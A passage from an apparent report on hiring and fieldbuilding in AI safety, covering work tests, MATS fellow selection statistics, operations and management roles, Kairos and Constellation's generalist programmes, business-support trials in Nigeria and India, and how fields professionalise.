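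It is hard to say how many of these people would have been good hires. The fieldbuilder judged them from conversations, and people who volunteer for such conversations are unusually keen. Few of the roughly 60 referrals that followed had led to offers, though the earliest was only two weeks old. One employer in Linnik and Ismaili's second study found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone whose background seemed less suitable excelled.

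Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. They are right if a longer search improves their chances enough to make up for the delay. Suppose an employer counts only the next two years, a good hire adds one month of useful work each month, and a bad hire uses up six months of colleagues' work in total. Hiring someone now with an even chance of being good gives an expected 0.5 × 24 − 0.5 × 6 = 9 months of work. Waiting six months for someone with an 80 percent chance is better, at 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 6 = 13.2 months. That falls to 8.4 months if the search takes a year, and to 6 months if it takes six months but the new candidate is no more likely to be good.

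An employer that has rejected 300 candidates should therefore ask whether the next 300 will be any different. If not, it would do better to improve how it selects people or change the job.

### Work tests, trials and interviews

A work test is a short sample of the job. A candidate for events manager might get two hours to plan a workshop for 40 people after the venue has cancelled. Linnik and Ismaili found that employers relied on work tests for operations jobs, even though they disagreed about other things. A good test lets a charity director who doesn't know the field's vocabulary show what she can do, as long as the task doesn't depend on it. But the test has to match the job. One candidate was tested on different skills from those the role was described as needing.

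In a paid trial, the candidate does real work for several days or weeks. The employer can see how they respond to criticism and what they do without instructions, which a two-hour test doesn't show well. Trials suit people who are between jobs, but even a strong candidate may drop out if they have to take a week's holiday and fly to California.

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and mark the answers against a guide they wrote beforehand. They might ask the charity director how she handled a budget shortfall, and give marks for spotting it early, telling staff honestly and protecting the most important work. Without a guide, an interviewer may give higher marks to someone who talks like the people already there. Consistent marking also lets the organisation check later whether high marks went to people who did well in the job.

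*Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full-stack engineer* describes a past hiring round at the Centre for Effective Altruism in which some stages ruled out far more applicants than others. The initial screening ruled out 37 of 85 applicants, the interview ruled out three of the remaining 48, and the trial task ruled out 27 of the 35 who did it. An earlier analysis of the same round found that involvement in effective altruism was a poor guide to who succeeded. Success here means getting through the hiring process, so none of these results show who would have done the job best.

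Results also don't transfer well from one job to another. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) argues that interviews and first impressions are unreliable, that self-assessments are even less reliable, and that someone who does badly in one role may do well in a seemingly similar one. One failed test is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a candidate is unsuited to the whole field.

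### Mentors' references and fellowships

The employers whom MATS Research interviewed put most weight on references from colleagues whose judgement they could calibrate. One complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". An employer learns much more from a mentor who has supervised 15 fellows, ranks the candidate third among them and has made accurate assessments in the past.

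A fellowship produces this kind of evidence because a mentor watches the fellow work for months. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Alumni with good jobs were probably more likely to reply. Still, the answers suggest that fellowships help people get hired by showing employers their ability as well as by improving it.

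Some employers told MATS Research that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which could assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research. These requests conflict only if one programme has to meet both. A month may be enough to rule out people who can't do the work, but not to find out who could lead a project.

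They also suggested that each fellow leave with a standard assessment from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste (a sense of which problems are worth working on), speed, communication and independence. But mentors may find these hard to separate. MATS already asks mentors to rate fellows' skill in their subject, how well they carry out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their mission alignment. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) analysed these ratings and found that a single factor explained 60 to 70 percent of the variation. Either fellows who are good at one thing are usually good at the rest, or mentors form a general impression and mark everything to match. If the second is true, mentors don't reliably judge these qualities separately even after months of working with a fellow. Asking mentors for an example to support each mark might help.

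### How MATS chose its tenth cohort

The same analysis describes in unusual detail how MATS chose fellows for the summer of 2026. It has no named author, and nothing in it confirms that MATS published it. But it uses MATS's internal application records and recommends changes to the next round, so it probably comes from someone who works at or with MATS.

About 2,200 people applied, and selection had three stages:

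1. Applicants described their background and chose research tracks. An AI model screened out those who clearly fell short.
2. An AI model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. On the track for empirical research, research skills counted for 50 percent, technical skills for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. About 600 people went through.
3. These people applied to particular mentors' research streams, which ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

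The scoring favoured applicants who had already worked on similar problems. It multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.6 for experience in a distant one. An applicant who scored 8 out of 10 for research, 7 for technical skills and 9 for soft skills would get a total of 7.8 with directly relevant experience, but 6.2 with distant experience. Some of this penalty is reasonable, since research skill doesn't transfer perfectly, but it means that what looks like a measure of competence also depends on where the applicant gained their experience.

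MATS's measure of motivation also measured applicants' familiarity with the field. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the application form asked people to rank risks from AI, to find out whether they wanted to work on AI safety for the right reasons. MATS scored how closely their order matched a reference list. The form also asked what courses they had taken and how long they had been involved. A newcomer who cared deeply could score badly on all three, while someone who knew the expected order could score well without caring much.

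The combined score was good at predicting which applicants the streams would rank. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, in a pair of empirical applicants where streams had ranked only one, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of this is circular, because low scorers never reached the streams and so couldn't be ranked. Among applicants who did reach the streams, the figure was 68 percent.

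Central scoring also missed people whom a mentor valued. Fourteen trainees of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs a separate selection process, had failed the second stage, but streams still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's process.

Ranking an applicant highly is only a prediction that they will do well. The tenth cohort had no mentor ratings when the analysis came out in May 2026, so the evidence on performance comes from earlier cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared information from the applications of 55 to 67 fellows per cohort with their mentors' later ratings. According to its text, applications could explain less than 25 percent of the variation in ratings, but its table gives 8, 34 and 26 percent for the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts.

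Such figures rise whenever an analyst adds another predictor, even a useless one, especially in small samples like these. If the analysis used five predictors for the seventh cohort and nine for each of the others, as its description suggests, the usual correction lowers the results to about 0, 23 and 12 percent, which correspond to validities of about 0, 0.5 and 0.35. MATS may therefore have had a fairly good method in one cohort and a nearly useless one in another, or the samples may be too small to tell.

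MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that, in all three cohorts it studied, applicants' coding test scores helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to how mentors later rated them. The main analysis recommends giving the test little or no weight.

This may go too far, because only people who got in have ratings. A university that admits only students with top grades will find that grades barely predict who does best there, but it would be a mistake to ignore grades when choosing whom to admit. Anyone MATS admitted with a weak coding score was probably strong in some other way, which would also make the test look less useful than it is. To find out how useful the test is, MATS could admit a few randomly chosen applicants with low coding scores and see how they do.

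The same difficulty affects other research programmes. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that none of the usual information on applicants to combined medical and research degrees predicted performance in the programme, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. They too were probably comparing people who had already passed a demanding selection process.

Judging research taste is harder still. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of its empirical applicants took a test of taste. Applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored highly, but the streams rarely ranked them. Even experienced researchers often disagree about taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of safety research proposals, including only pairs on which the researchers who rated them felt confident. It estimates that human researchers would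 agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed 60 percent of the time, not far above chance. A programme that tests taste should therefore have more than one person mark each answer and be wary of leaving close decisions to an AI model.

Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from the sixth cohort to the ninth, even though MATS changed how it selected people. The interpretation in the main analysis is that the pool of applicants limits the quality of fellows more than the selection procedure does. Mentors may also have raised their expectations as fellows improved, in which case the ratings would not show the improvement.

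### What outside help can and cannot supply

An outside recruiter can do several of these tasks better than a small team. Interviewees in Linnik and Ismaili's second study had faced interviewers who knew little about the job they were filling, and some who relied heavily on questions written by AI. A recruiter can write the interview guide, send rejected candidates useful feedback, and find an experienced finance director to design and mark a finance test. A recruiter who works for many organisations could also record each candidate's scores and ask a year later how the new employee was doing. Fifty employers together might learn from such records, though one that makes three hires a year could not learn much from its own.

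Outside help could also spare candidates from taking similar tests repeatedly. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, in which graduates of any subject took one national assessment. Those who passed could approach any federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them.

However, a shared test can cause every employer to miss the same good candidate. If five employers each have an independent 30 percent chance of recognising a good candidate, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will. If all five rely on one test that has a 30 percent chance of recognising the candidate, that chance falls to 30 percent. A shared test is safer if employers use it only to rule out people who clearly can't do the work, and make the final choice themselves.

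Outsiders can't decide what an organisation needs, and they have rarely worked with a candidate long enough for their opinion to replace a trusted colleague's reference. They also can't make a founder share power. A reader of the fieldbuilder's findings suspected that some young founders reject senior candidates as a poor cultural fit because the founders are uncomfortable delegating to someone who might disagree with them. Before advertising for a chief operating officer, a recruiter could ask the founder which decisions the new hire could make alone. If the founder can't name any, the organisation isn't ready to fill the role.

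## Supplying management and operations

A founder who knows which decisions to delegate still needs someone to delegate them to. 80,000 Hours describes several senior jobs that AI safety organisations struggle to fill. People in these jobs contribute mainly by making their colleagues more productive.

### How managers raise other people's output

A chief operating officer (COO) helps the leader make strategic decisions, then builds the systems to carry them out, such as those for hiring, paying and managing people. In a small team, the COO may also run a hiring round or an event. This work can benefit the whole staff. If a research group loses two people a year because nobody has settled how pay rises work, and each replacement needs six months to become useful, a clear pay policy could save the group a year of work annually.

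A chief of staff mainly helps one person, usually the chief executive. Some sit in on most of the leader's meetings and manage the inbox, while others take over part of the leader's job, such as managing some of the staff. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that leading an important hiring round was valuable partly because it freed the CEO for more urgent strategic questions. The role is most valuable when other people's work is held up waiting for the leader. If six projects stall for a week each month waiting for a director to review them, a chief of staff who can approve routine requests speeds up all six.

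A recruiting lead looks for candidates, designs work tests and manages hiring rounds. The organisation hires better staff, and its researchers spend less time reading applications. Recruiters can also refer strong runners-up to other employers. Because those employers benefit without paying the recruiter's salary, a single organisation may spend less on recruiting than would be best for the field.

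A research manager plans projects with researchers, sets goals, keeps people motivated, reviews papers and handles logistics. This can ease the shortage of supervisors. For example, a senior researcher might spend four hours a week on each junior, half of it on planning, encouragement and arranging equipment. If a research manager takes over that half, the senior researcher can supervise twice as many juniors in the same time.

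Research managers often don't need to be great researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job very well, though they need some familiarity with the research. They would presumably still rely on a senior researcher to judge whether an experiment was worth running.

### An operations lead or one more researcher

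In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, each spends one day of a five-day week on contracts, travel, equipment and recruitment, so the group does 40 days of research a week. An eleventh researcher who lost the same day would add four days of research, while an operations lead who took over all of this work would add ten.

This comparison is a common argument for hiring operations staff, but it relies on an unstated assumption that the new lead can do the work twice as fast as the researchers. Together they spend ten days a week on operations, and the lead works only five.

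| Change | Days of research per week | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| An eleventh researcher | 44 | 4 |
| An operations lead half as fast as the researchers | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| An operations lead as fast as the researchers | 45 | 5 |
| An operations lead twice as fast as the researchers | 50 | 10 |

A lead could quite plausibly do operations work twice as fast as the researchers, because someone who handles every visa application learns the rules once, while ten researchers would each have to learn them. A good lead may also find that some of the work is unnecessary. But a lead who has to keep asking the researchers what they want could easily be slower than they were, and one who is less than 80 percent as fast would add less than an eleventh researcher.

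The result also depends on how much time the group was losing. If the ten researchers lost only 5 percent of their time, as at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an operations lead could free at most two and a half days a week, while an eleventh researcher would add almost five. But the table counts every research day as equal, which understates the benefit of an operations lead if the freed days belong to those who supervise the others.

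### Hard and soft operations

Organisations can usually hire people from outside AI safety for hard operations, such as finance, law and human resources, but soft operations, such as programme and talent management, require knowledge of the field. Kairos and Constellation think staff in soft operations need this knowledge to spot valuable opportunities that a newcomer would miss.

An accountant from any charity could do the hard operations in a finance lead's job, such as running the payroll, closing the books and preparing for an audit. But the finance lead may also advise on how much money to keep in reserve. An organisation that thinks the next three years will decide how AI turns out has a reason to spend quickly, while one whose donors hold most of their wealth in AI shares has a reason to save. An accountant who had never thought about either might recommend the usual six months of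 spending.

Much of a fellowship manager's job is booking housing, paying stipends and helping people get visas, even though the role seems a clear case of soft operations. Someone who had run a university summer school could do all these tasks. But the manager may also choose mentors, notice that two fellows are duplicating each other's work or decide whose project deserves an extension, which requires knowledge of the field.

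The distinction therefore works better for tasks than for jobs. Employers can use it to split jobs so that scarce people spend more of their time on work that needs their skills. If a fellowship manager spends three days a week on logistics and two on decisions that need context, an events specialist could take over the logistics, leaving the manager time to make the decisions for two fellowships. An employer that advertises for one person to do both has to find someone with both sets of skills.

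### Training generalists

The simplest way to supply more of these people is to train them. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that a shortage of generalists had become the field's binding constraint. They expected about 20 programmes to train 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows that year, and about seven to train around 300 non-research fellows. They estimated that the main fieldbuilding options, Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship and a few places on Constellation's Astra Fellowship, led to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

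They also wrote that an advertised research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research job may attract hundreds of applications but at most five from people who meet the core requirements. Their evidence came from two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months.

Kairos and Constellation also say that a few thousand people in the field do research and a few hundred do non-research work, so fellowships train the two groups in roughly their existing proportions. This makes the fellowship numbers weaker evidence that fellowships favour research too heavily. Vacancies are a better comparison. On the 80,000 Hours job board, about three times as many vacancies had a research tag as an operations tag, but research fellows outnumber other fellows by about seven or eight to one. Fellowships therefore do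 seem to favour research too heavily, unless employers can fill many of their operations jobs from outside the field.

The numbers of qualified applicants are more direct evidence of a shortage, though they are anecdotes from organisations that were launching a programme to solve it. The core requirements also include knowledge of AI safety, so an employer willing to teach this would immediately have more qualified applicants, even if no new generalists were trained.

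Kairos and Constellation claim that generalists are harder to find than researchers, though not that they do more good, and that the field has more good ideas than people able to carry them out. They think additional researchers outside the top 10 percent add less than they used to, and that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. They also doubt that research fellowships will fill the gap, because these programmes seem to steer people who are open to several careers towards research more often than away from it.

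They responded with the Generator Residency, a programme in Berkeley that ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Participants spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and refining project ideas, then carried out a project alone or in a group. The organisers promised them office space, generous project budgets and mentors from organisations such as Redwood Research and METR. Selected residents could continue for another three months.

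Twenty-seven people took part in the first round. Several of their projects aimed to bring people into the field or to help its organisations run better:

- Two residents organised Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September for experienced professionals who were considering a move into AI safety.
- Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field about their difficulties and began piloting a series of workshops on managing people.
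- One worked as chief of staff for the founder of a new organisation, and spent most of the time on recruitment.
- Two others planned an eight-day programme in Washington to introduce 15 technical AI safety professionals to careers in AI policy.

Kairos and Constellation hoped to place more than half of the job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months of the programme ending. If all 27 residents were looking for jobs, that would mean at least 14 placements by the end of August 2027. Neither organisation seems to have published placement results since the residency ended. Kairos called the first cohort successful in a job advert for a programme lead, but gave no figures.

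Even a high placement rate would not show that a programme of this kind can supply the senior people employers find hardest to hire, since three months is too short to produce an experienced COO. It may still help indirectly, by supplying junior staff who are later promoted. 80,000 Hours reports that many AI safety organisations promote junior staff into senior jobs because they can't find experienced people who understand their views. One expert said they would give up several years of management experience in a candidate to get someone who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. A junior generalist who joins this year might therefore be running a team in two or three years, which is useful only if the work can still matter by then.

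### Kairos's grant and change of strategy

Kairos has since acted on the same diagnosis at a much larger scale. Until early 2026, it concentrated on programmes that added little cost per extra participant. This let a very small team expand Pathfinder from 15 university organisers per semester to more than 100 and grow its mentorship programme, SPAR, fivefold.

In February, Kairos decided to run a wider range of projects with a much bigger team. It attributed the decision to a new view of what the field lacked, more confidence in its ability to run ambitious projects, and more available funding. The $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving covers two years of this work. Kairos is now setting up an operations team and hiring research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors. It is also forming a special projects team for opportunities that are short-lived or that no other organisation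 is set up to pursue.

Most of the grant will probably be spent on things other than salaries. Kairos expects to have 18 staff by the end of 2026. Even if they all earned $270,000, the top of the range it advertised, their pay would total less than $5 million a year, and the grant averages $25 million a year. The rest can pay for workshops, stipends and other projects.

In the short run, the expansion also makes generalists scarcer for other organisations. Kairos advertised ten jobs, most of them for people who can run programmes, events or teams. It estimated that the main existing routes supplied five to ten such people a year, so its own hiring could use up a year's supply before it places anyone elsewhere. Other organisations gain overall only if the new staff find or train many more people than Kairos has hired.

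MATS also has a new track for founders and fieldbuilders, and a programme called Gen Stream has run a pilot. If these efforts grow quickly, the shortage of junior generalists could ease within a year or two, as the operations shortage did after 2018, but senior managers could still be scarce.

### Placing staff and sharing services

A fieldbuilder can also place someone in an organisation and pay part or all of the cost at first, as with the Generator residents who worked as chiefs of staff. The organisation gets help immediately and can see how the person works before offering them a job. But a funder learns little about how much the organisation values help it gets for free. The funder learns more if the subsidy shrinks over several months, because the organisation then has to decide whether to start paying.

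Small organisations often need a specialist for only part of the week. If five think tanks each need a finance lead one day a week, a shared service can employ one experienced person for all five. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety organisations almost always leave payroll and taxes to junior staff or outside consultants, so this kind of outsourcing is well established.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, gives operations support to university research groups. Universities have their own finance and personnel departments, but these can be slow to hire a contractor or approve an unusual purchase. An outside nonprofit can sometimes act faster, so this support is most useful to research groups that have money they can't easily spend.

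Organisations can also hire freelancers. Marais (2026), in *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers*, argues that a few days of paid work let an organisation and a newcomer try each other out with little to lose. If the work goes well, the newcomer has something to show other employers. Marais had just received a first offer of paid work in the field, and thought a full-time job offer would have been unlikely at that stage.

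A commenter who makes grants for a foundation outside effective altruism pointed out that freelancing works much better for tasks with a clear end and standard of quality, such as web design, a research memo or a one-off database clean-up. But someone inside the organisation still has to define the task and write down the background, and a stretched team may not have time for that. Freelancers may also notice deeper problems, such as a dispute over who makes which decisions, and keep quiet because raising them would be awkward. Permanent staff have more reason to deal with such problems.

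The commenter also noted that careful vetting is hard to justify for a short contract, even though bad work can do harm. Marais suggests a shared directory of vetted freelancers, which would let many clients rely on the same vetting, but it might not make organisations trust people they don't know. A part-time finance chief in Australia told Marais that she could learn what she needed about an organisation on the job. But her clients had wanted to know that she shared their values, and she had found those clients through personal contacts. Finance is the standard example of hard operations, so if employers want this reassurance there, they will probably want it for other work too.

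### Starting new organisations

Incubators help people found organisations, usually with advice, contacts and some early money or administrative support. They add capacity when existing organisations can't grow fast enough to use the people and funding available. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an essay by a founder of Apollo Research written soon after it was founded, guessed that the field had two to 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. The estimate was based on intuition, mainly from seeing who had failed to get jobs or places on training programmes.

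The essay argues that funders lose little when a new organisation fails, because many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work and can look for jobs at other organisations afterwards. It suggests a starter grant for groups of up to five people, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. A group of five would cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million.

This argument is reasonable for researchers who would otherwise be left out, but weaker for founders and managers, who are scarce and would often have been useful elsewhere. New organisations also duplicate some kinds of work. Four groups of five people need four leaders, boards and sets of accounts, while one group of 20 needs one of each. The essay answers that people with little experience can learn to lead research, and that many capable mentors are stuck in company jobs where they do little mentoring.

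Its author had expected operations to be a bottleneck for Apollo but found plenty of good candidates and outside help. Some charities, for instance, offer fiscal sponsorship, handling a new project's legal and financial administration. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Kairos found years later. A new group can contract out its payroll, and its few members can coordinate by talking every day, but a group of 40 needs managers, whom a fiscal sponsor can't provide.

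Kairos plans to launch an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. It lists Catalyze, Halcyon and one run by BlueDot among existing incubators, but sees a gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders know the field well. It wants to make new nonprofits much easier to start and run. If it provides shared finance, legal and hiring support, it could avoid much of the duplication that comes with many small organisations.

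### Trials in Nigeria and India

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of any of these approaches in AI safety, but economists have tested similar help in ordinary companies. *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared four kinds of support for small firms in Nigeria. The 753 firms had two to 15 workers each and had applied to a government programme in Lagos and Abuja. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups of about 150, one of which received no support.

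| Support | What the firm received | Cost per firm | Results after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours online and 12 days in class for the owner | $2,000 | No clear effect on practices or growth |
| Consulting | 88 hours of individual advice over six to nine months | $4,000 | Better practices, with higher sales, profits and employment |
| Insourcing | Help to recruit a full-time marketing or accounting specialist, with a shrinking wage subsidy | $2,000 | Better practices, but an unclear effect on growth |
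| Outsourcing | A specialist from another company for at least one day a week, with the same subsidy | $2,000 | Better practices, with higher sales, profits and employment |

Most firms that could choose a specialist chose one in marketing. VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021) reports that outsourcing raised profits by about $100 a month, about a tenth of what the firms had been earning. At that rate, the extra profit covers the programme's cost in under two years. At least a third of the firms kept their specialists after the subsidy ended, so they evidently thought the help was worth paying for.

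Experience may partly explain why outsourcing had clearer results than insourcing. Innovation Growth Lab reports that the employees whom firms recruited were about 29 years old on average and had three and a half years' experience, while the outsourced specialists were about as experienced as the consultants, who averaged more than 12 years. An expert working one day a week may help a firm more than a much less experienced employee working five. The trial can't confirm this because it was smaller than planned. Its results are consistent with insourcing having the same effect on growth as outsourcing, or no effect.

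The finding about training probably applies best to AI safety. Founders of small nonprofits are busy, like owners of small firms, and a course gives them more to do, whereas a specialist takes work away. The size of the profits applies much less well. Marketing specialists helped the Nigerian firms by finding products that customers wanted and reaching more buyers. A think tank has no measure equivalent to profit, and a communications specialist who doubled its readership might not change any policy.

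The Nigerian research is also relevant to Marais's directory. In a follow-up experiment, Anderson and McKenzie found that firms knew little about the available providers and cared about quality ratings, but that giving them this information did not by itself get them to start using the services. They suggest that firms may need a subsidy to see the value for themselves. Marais also proposes a pilot in which several organisations each commit to one freelance project, which is closer to what worked in Nigeria.

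A trial in India tested more intensive help for much larger firms. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, offered free consulting to 66 textile firms near Mumbai, and 17 agreed. Those 17 had about 270 employees each and 28 plants between them. Consultants first spent a month examining each plant in the experiment and recommending improvements. They then stayed another four months at the 11 randomly chosen treatment firms to help put the recommendations into practice.

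The consultants wanted the plants to adopt 38 standard practices, such as maintaining machines regularly and reviewing quality problems every day. Plants that received only the diagnosis increased their use of them by 12 percentage points, while plants that also received the four months of help increased it by 38 percentage points. Advice alone therefore had some effect, but it had much more when the consultants stayed to help carry it out.

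Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, according to the published version by Bloom and colleagues. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that quality defects fell by about half and that the researchers estimated a rise in annual profits of about $325,000 per plant. The consulting cost the project about $75,000 per treatment plant, at a steep discount. A firm buying it on its own would probably have paid about $250,000, which it could still have recovered within a year.

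These results come from only 17 firms. Firms that refused to take part often said they didn't need help or couldn't spare senior managers for a day a week, so the organisations that accept help may also be the most likely to use it. Textile plants also make the same kind of product every day, so a manager soon finds out whether a new procedure has reduced flaws in the cloth, while a safety researcher may not know for years whether a project was useful. The Indian evidence is therefore more relevant to an AI safety organisation's finances, purchasing and hiring than to how it chooses its research.

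### A trial with nonprofits

A larger trial is more relevant in one important respect, because it involved charities. *Improving Capacity among Nonprofits* (Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues, 2010) studied the Compassion Capital Fund, an American government programme that paid ten intermediary organisations to strengthen community and faith-based groups. The trial randomly assigned 237 of 454 eligible applicants to receive help and the other 217 to wait for 15 months. The first group received an average of 43 hours of individual assistance, compared with about 15 in the control group. Most charities in the first group also received a grant, which averaged $10,712.

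The assisted charities improved more than the control group in all five areas studied, including leadership, fundraising and how they ran their organisations. For example, the share with a written strategic plan rose from 43 to 64 percent, compared with 45 to 53 percent in the control group. Of 120 specific outcomes, 30 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about six. One of the 30 favoured the control group, whose charities received more money from state and local governments than the assisted charities did.

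Many of these outcomes largely measure whether charities received the programme's help. Of the ten outcomes the report lists as having the largest effects, six concern whether people attended training or the charity had an assessment of its strengths and needs, both of which the intermediaries supplied. These results show that the charities took up the help, but not that they did more for the people they served.

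The trial found no significant effect on whether the charities served more clients or expanded their programmes. Minzner and colleagues point out that fifteen months may have been too short for the effects of better management to reach clients. The study also did not measure whether clients' lives improved, so it leaves the last steps of the theory of change untested.

The gains in management may also be smaller than they appear. Charities reported their own progress, and those that had received help and money may have wanted to show they had used them well. The full follow-up survey reached 87 percent of the assisted charities but only 63 percent of the control group. Minzner and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers, but no adjustment can fully correct for unknown differences between the charities that replied and those that didn't.

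AI safety organisations also differ from the charities in the study. Volunteers held 77 percent of the posts at those charities, and a quarter of the charities had annual revenues below $25,000. A $10,000 grant and some help with bookkeeping could change a lot at such charities, but would hardly matter to a research group with a budget of several million dollars. The trial is more useful as a warning to funders not to count strategic plans and training sessions as evidence that an organisation is achieving more.

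### Missing people or missing procedures

These trials help answer an objection to supplying people, which is that AI safety organisations may mainly lack written procedures, records and ways of measuring progress, so new staff would struggle for the same reasons as current staff. When Effective Altruism Norway asked operations staff about their problems in 2019, a lack of documented procedures came top. The six-year-old organisation mentioned earlier had to ask former employees how it had made its decisions. Hiring another manager would not have solved that problem, because the new manager could also leave without recording what they knew.

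The Indian trial gives this objection some support. The plants became more productive even though the consultants left after a few months and added no permanent staff, which shows that an organisation can have enough people but poor procedures.

But procedures also depend on people. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a return visit to the Indian firms in 2017. The treatment plants had used 25 percent of the recommended practices before the trial, 60 percent by the end of the first study and 46 percent by the return visit. They were more likely to have dropped a practice if the plant manager had changed or the directors were busy. The control plants had dropped practices too, so the gap between the groups was still about 20 percentage points.

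The practices had also spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but rarely to other firms in the study. Publishing a good handbook for AI safety organisations may therefore achieve less than hoped. However, these organisations share offices, funders and staff, which should help good practices spread between them.

In Nigeria, teaching owners better practices had little effect, but giving them a specialist to do the work had more. The two trials suggest that someone needs time to introduce a procedure and a reason to keep it going. An AI safety organisation with capable operations staff may only need a consultant to help them set up better systems. An organisation where nobody has time to use those systems probably needs to hire someone first.

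A fieldbuilder could offer both by lending an experienced operations lead to an organisation for four months. The lead would set up hiring guides, budgets and records of decisions, and train a junior colleague who would stay on. One person could help three organisations a year. In India, the original improvement in the treatment plants faded by about 6 percent a year, but those firms were about 20 years old and fairly stable. 80,000 Hours knows of an AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 in a year, and an organisation growing that fast would probably need to replace many of its procedures long before they fell out of use.

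## Professionalisation and how fields have grown

Procedures last longer when a whole occupation shares them. Accountants everywhere learn much the same rules, but AI safety has few shared rules for the jobs specific to it. Someone who runs a research fellowship well has usually learned how on the job, and a new employer has to ask around to find out how good they are.

Professionalisation is the process by which an occupation gains shared standards, recognised training and credentials, and authority that outsiders accept. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning an accepted claim to deal with a certain kind of problem, such as doctors' claim to treat illness. Occupations make these claims in the workplace, to the public and in law, and justify them with abstract knowledge. Safety researchers make such a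 claim when they argue that governments should ask them, rather than the company's own engineers, whether a model is safe to release.

A new research field also has to overcome resistance from other academics. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005) that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the existing field. They proposed that its success then depends on jobs, money, places to recruit people, and presenting its ideas in a way that appeals to potential recruits.

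A field can grow, and its organisations can become better managed, without professionalising. It could grow tenfold while every employer still relied on private recommendations. Similarly, a think tank could manage its budgets and staff appraisals well even if nobody outside it recognised its staff's expertise.

### The parts of a strong field

*The Strong Field Framework* (2009), a guide for funders by the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, defines a field as a community of people and organisations working towards a common goal with common approaches. It lists five components of a strong field: shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding and supporting policy.

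Shared identity means that members see themselves as part of the field and agree on its purpose. This has probably become harder to achieve in AI safety as the field has broadened. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field began with a focus on alignment and has expanded into technical governance and system safety, in response to critics who found it too narrow. An engineer who joins to improve system safety may not share the founders' worry about human extinction.

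Standards of practice include agreed methods, training and credentials. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This is partly due to the measure, since nobody has had time to replicate a new paper's results when it is published. Navaie also coded the papers alone and did not compare them with ordinary machine learning papers. Still, the result suggests that safety researchers rarely arrange an outside check before they publish. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification.

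Professionalisation also includes career ladders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that researchers can see their next step, usually a course and then a fellowship, while generalists depend mostly on personal connections.

A knowledge base needs researchers and somewhere for them to publish and debate. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that the field had no conference of its own, only workshops at larger ones. A peer-reviewed journal, *The Alignment Journal*, is now in preparation. It announced eight senior editors in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its seven advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year and works on safety at OpenAI. His involvement is the kind of high-status support that Frickel and Gross had in mind.

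However, much of what AI safety organisations produce would not qualify for the journal. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. They will reject benchmark papers, as well as evaluations that don't advance theory, and for now they are unlikely to review work on governance or security.

Some leaders in AI safety have worked in several sectors. Geoffrey Irving, another of the journal's advisers, led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and then co-founded a nonprofit. In its framework, Bridgespan also calls for broad support from the groups a field affects, but it notes that some fields, such as conflict resolution, succeeded without that support.

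Funding is growing and becoming more organised. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders, three of which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Most of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

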